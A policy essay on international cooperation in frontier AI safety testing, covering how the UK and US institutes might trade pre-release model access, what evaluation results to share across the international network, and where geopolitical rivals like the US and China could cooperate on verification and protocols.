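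The UK can offer expertise in return. UK AISI has a budget of about £66 million a year, according to the Greek site Reporter. Its testers helped OpenAI and Anthropic strengthen their safeguards in 2025, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. American companies would lose this free help if the US government excluded British testers. This gives the UK some leverage, but the US could hire more testers, while the UK can't quickly produce a frontier developer.

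The UK could also offer test content, such as use of the Zero Energy range, although Help Net Security notes that the American company SpecterOps helped to build it. The UK has less to gain from bargaining over Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Inspect is open source, so the UK can't threaten to withhold it, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that evaluators in several countries, including the US, already use it. This wide use does give British engineers some influence over how others test.

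A government can also make entry to its market conditional on testing. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, proposed in July 2026 that a UK regulator should be able to compel access to models and set conditions for their release. With such a law, the UK could offer to count an American test towards its own requirements if the US government supplied the full report and allowed some British tests. Without such a law, a developer gains little when the UK accepts an American result, because it can already refuse the British test. The EU is in a stronger position because it has a larger market and already has legal powers over developers.

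Threatening to close a market could also backfire. A developer might release its model later in the UK, or not at all, leaving British companies with weaker tools than their competitors. President Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", so he might retaliate against a country that tried to force American companies to hand over their models.

Intelligence may be the UK's most valuable contribution, but it is a poor bargaining chip. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, could warn the US about hostile groups that misuse American models. If the UK withheld a warning to get access to a model, both countries would be less safe, and the US might withhold warnings of its own.

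Other countries are trying to depend less on the US. SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reports that at the G7 summit in June, President Macron called the restriction on Anthropic's models "strictly nationalist" and said France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. The British government is investing £1.6 billion in domestic AI companies and hardware. That is far less than OpenAI spends on research and development in a year, so it probably won't soon give the UK a frontier model to bargain with.

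The published accounts don't say what the UK offered in October, if anything. Narayan credited talks at the UN and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). Most countries would struggle to get that kind of attention, so Kenya or Singapore can't count on the same outcome.

### Which information the institutes should share

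Even a willing American government wouldn't want to share everything. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the two institutes should give the rest of the Network. She asks whether the information might include a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help somebody build more capable models or endanger national security. If the answer to both questions is no, the institutes should share it. If either answer is a clear yes, they should keep it from the Network for now. Anything less certain needs a separate decision. She sorts the main types of information like this:

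| Advice | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, evaluation software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, forecasts of risks and capabilities, results of tests on released models, pre-release results once the model is out |
| Don't share with the Network by default, but perhaps with a trusted ally | Pre-release results before the model is out, access to unreleased models, model weights and other company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

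This is a serious obstacle to an acceptance agreement among all ten members. To rely on one another's tests before a release, members would have to share the results that Thurnherr advises the two institutes to withhold from the Network. An agreement between two close allies would fit her advice better. The wider group could still accept results after a release. Those results would help a government decide how to protect its hospitals and banks, but they would come too late to influence the release.

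Thurnherr adds that sharing methods and standards would benefit the United States by sparing its companies conflicting demands abroad, but she also warns of a research "monoculture".

Thurnherr's framework treats the British and American institutes as similarly placed because both had privileged access to developers. The events of 2026 made their positions different. The UK now has reason to fear that Washington or the developer might object if it shared its results on an American model with Japan, and might deny it access to the next model. An agreement between the UK and Japan could therefore depend on American consent even though the US hadn't signed it. Thurnherr did expect her framework to need frequent revision, and she mentioned that the two institutes might lose their information advantage.

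### Cooperation between rivals

China and the US have even less reason to show each other their evaluations. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compare four kinds of joint work: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They ask whether each would advance dangerous capabilities generally, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm. They judge verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations.

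In verification, one side checks a claim the other has already made. For example, an inspector might confirm that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, without searching for everything else the developer used. The two sides can limit in advance what the inspector will see. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Verification still has risks. An inspector in a data centre might learn about its security, or a partner might hide a back door in jointly written software.

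In the paper, protocols are written procedures and best practices, which mostly record what both sides already know. For instance, American and Chinese experts could agree on how to report an incident without either side having access to the other's models.

Evaluations are harder because testers try to discover what a model can do. If they use a technique that brings out more of its abilities, a rival could apply it to its own models. Asking a model to "think step by step" began as such a technique and improved performance on many tasks. A precise test of a dangerous ability also lets a hostile developer measure its progress. Cyber tests can reveal what a government knows about weaknesses in its own networks, and joint tests may give foreign staff access to machines they could tamper with.

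Bucknall and colleagues base these judgements on technical reasoning and don't compare the risks with the benefits of cooperating. They don't advise rivals against all cooperation on evaluations. Tests for false or biased answers reveal few secrets, and a model that has to work in many languages needs testers from many countries. Sharing evaluation software such as Inspect is less risky than sharing the tests that run on it.

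Rival states may be able to agree on a report format, and on ways to confirm that the model on sale is the one a laboratory tested, long before they accept each other's scores. The US has little need to trade for access to many Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights and American testers can download them, whereas China can't get the leading American models this way.

Axios reported in September 2026 that the US and China had agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for AI incidents. The two governments could use the channel to warn each other of incidents without testing each other's models. It is unclear whether the dialogue will cover testing.

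### Dependence or resilience

A pessimistic reading of the British dispute is that reciprocity depends on one government's consent. The White House apparently needed only to ask, and the UK had no treaty or law to invoke. When pressed on how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

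An optimist would reply that the two governments settled the matter within weeks, despite disagreeing over global regulation. UK AISI then published detailed results on an OpenAI model with its safeguards disabled. The US government could have insisted on its request but apparently decided that cooperation mattered more.

More shared models would strengthen the optimist's case only slowly. To use invented figures, UK AISI might receive 70% of important new models before release if the pessimist were right, and 95% if the optimist were. Each model shared would then favour the optimist by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4 to 1, and each refusal would favour the pessimist by 0.30/0.05, or 6 to 1. It would therefore take about six shared models to outweigh one refusal. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for the optimist, because models shared in the same month, while relations are good, are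 weak evidence of what will happen in the next dispute.

A better test may come in 2027, when Prime Minister Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to promote common global standards that Trump has said he would resist. If the UK keeps getting access to American models during that dispute, including those that Anthropic releases only to selected partners, there will be much stronger evidence that the US will reciprocate. The timing of access also matters, since a model shared the day before release leaves little time for evaluation. A written American guarantee would strengthen the evidence further, especially if it survived a change of president.

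All of this evidence concerns access, but reciprocity would also require the US to accept British findings. The public record of the dispute does not show that it has agreed to do so. The clearest sign of acceptance would be an American agency relying on a British evaluation instead of running its own. That could happen first with a narrow evaluation, such as a cyber test on a range that only the UK has built.
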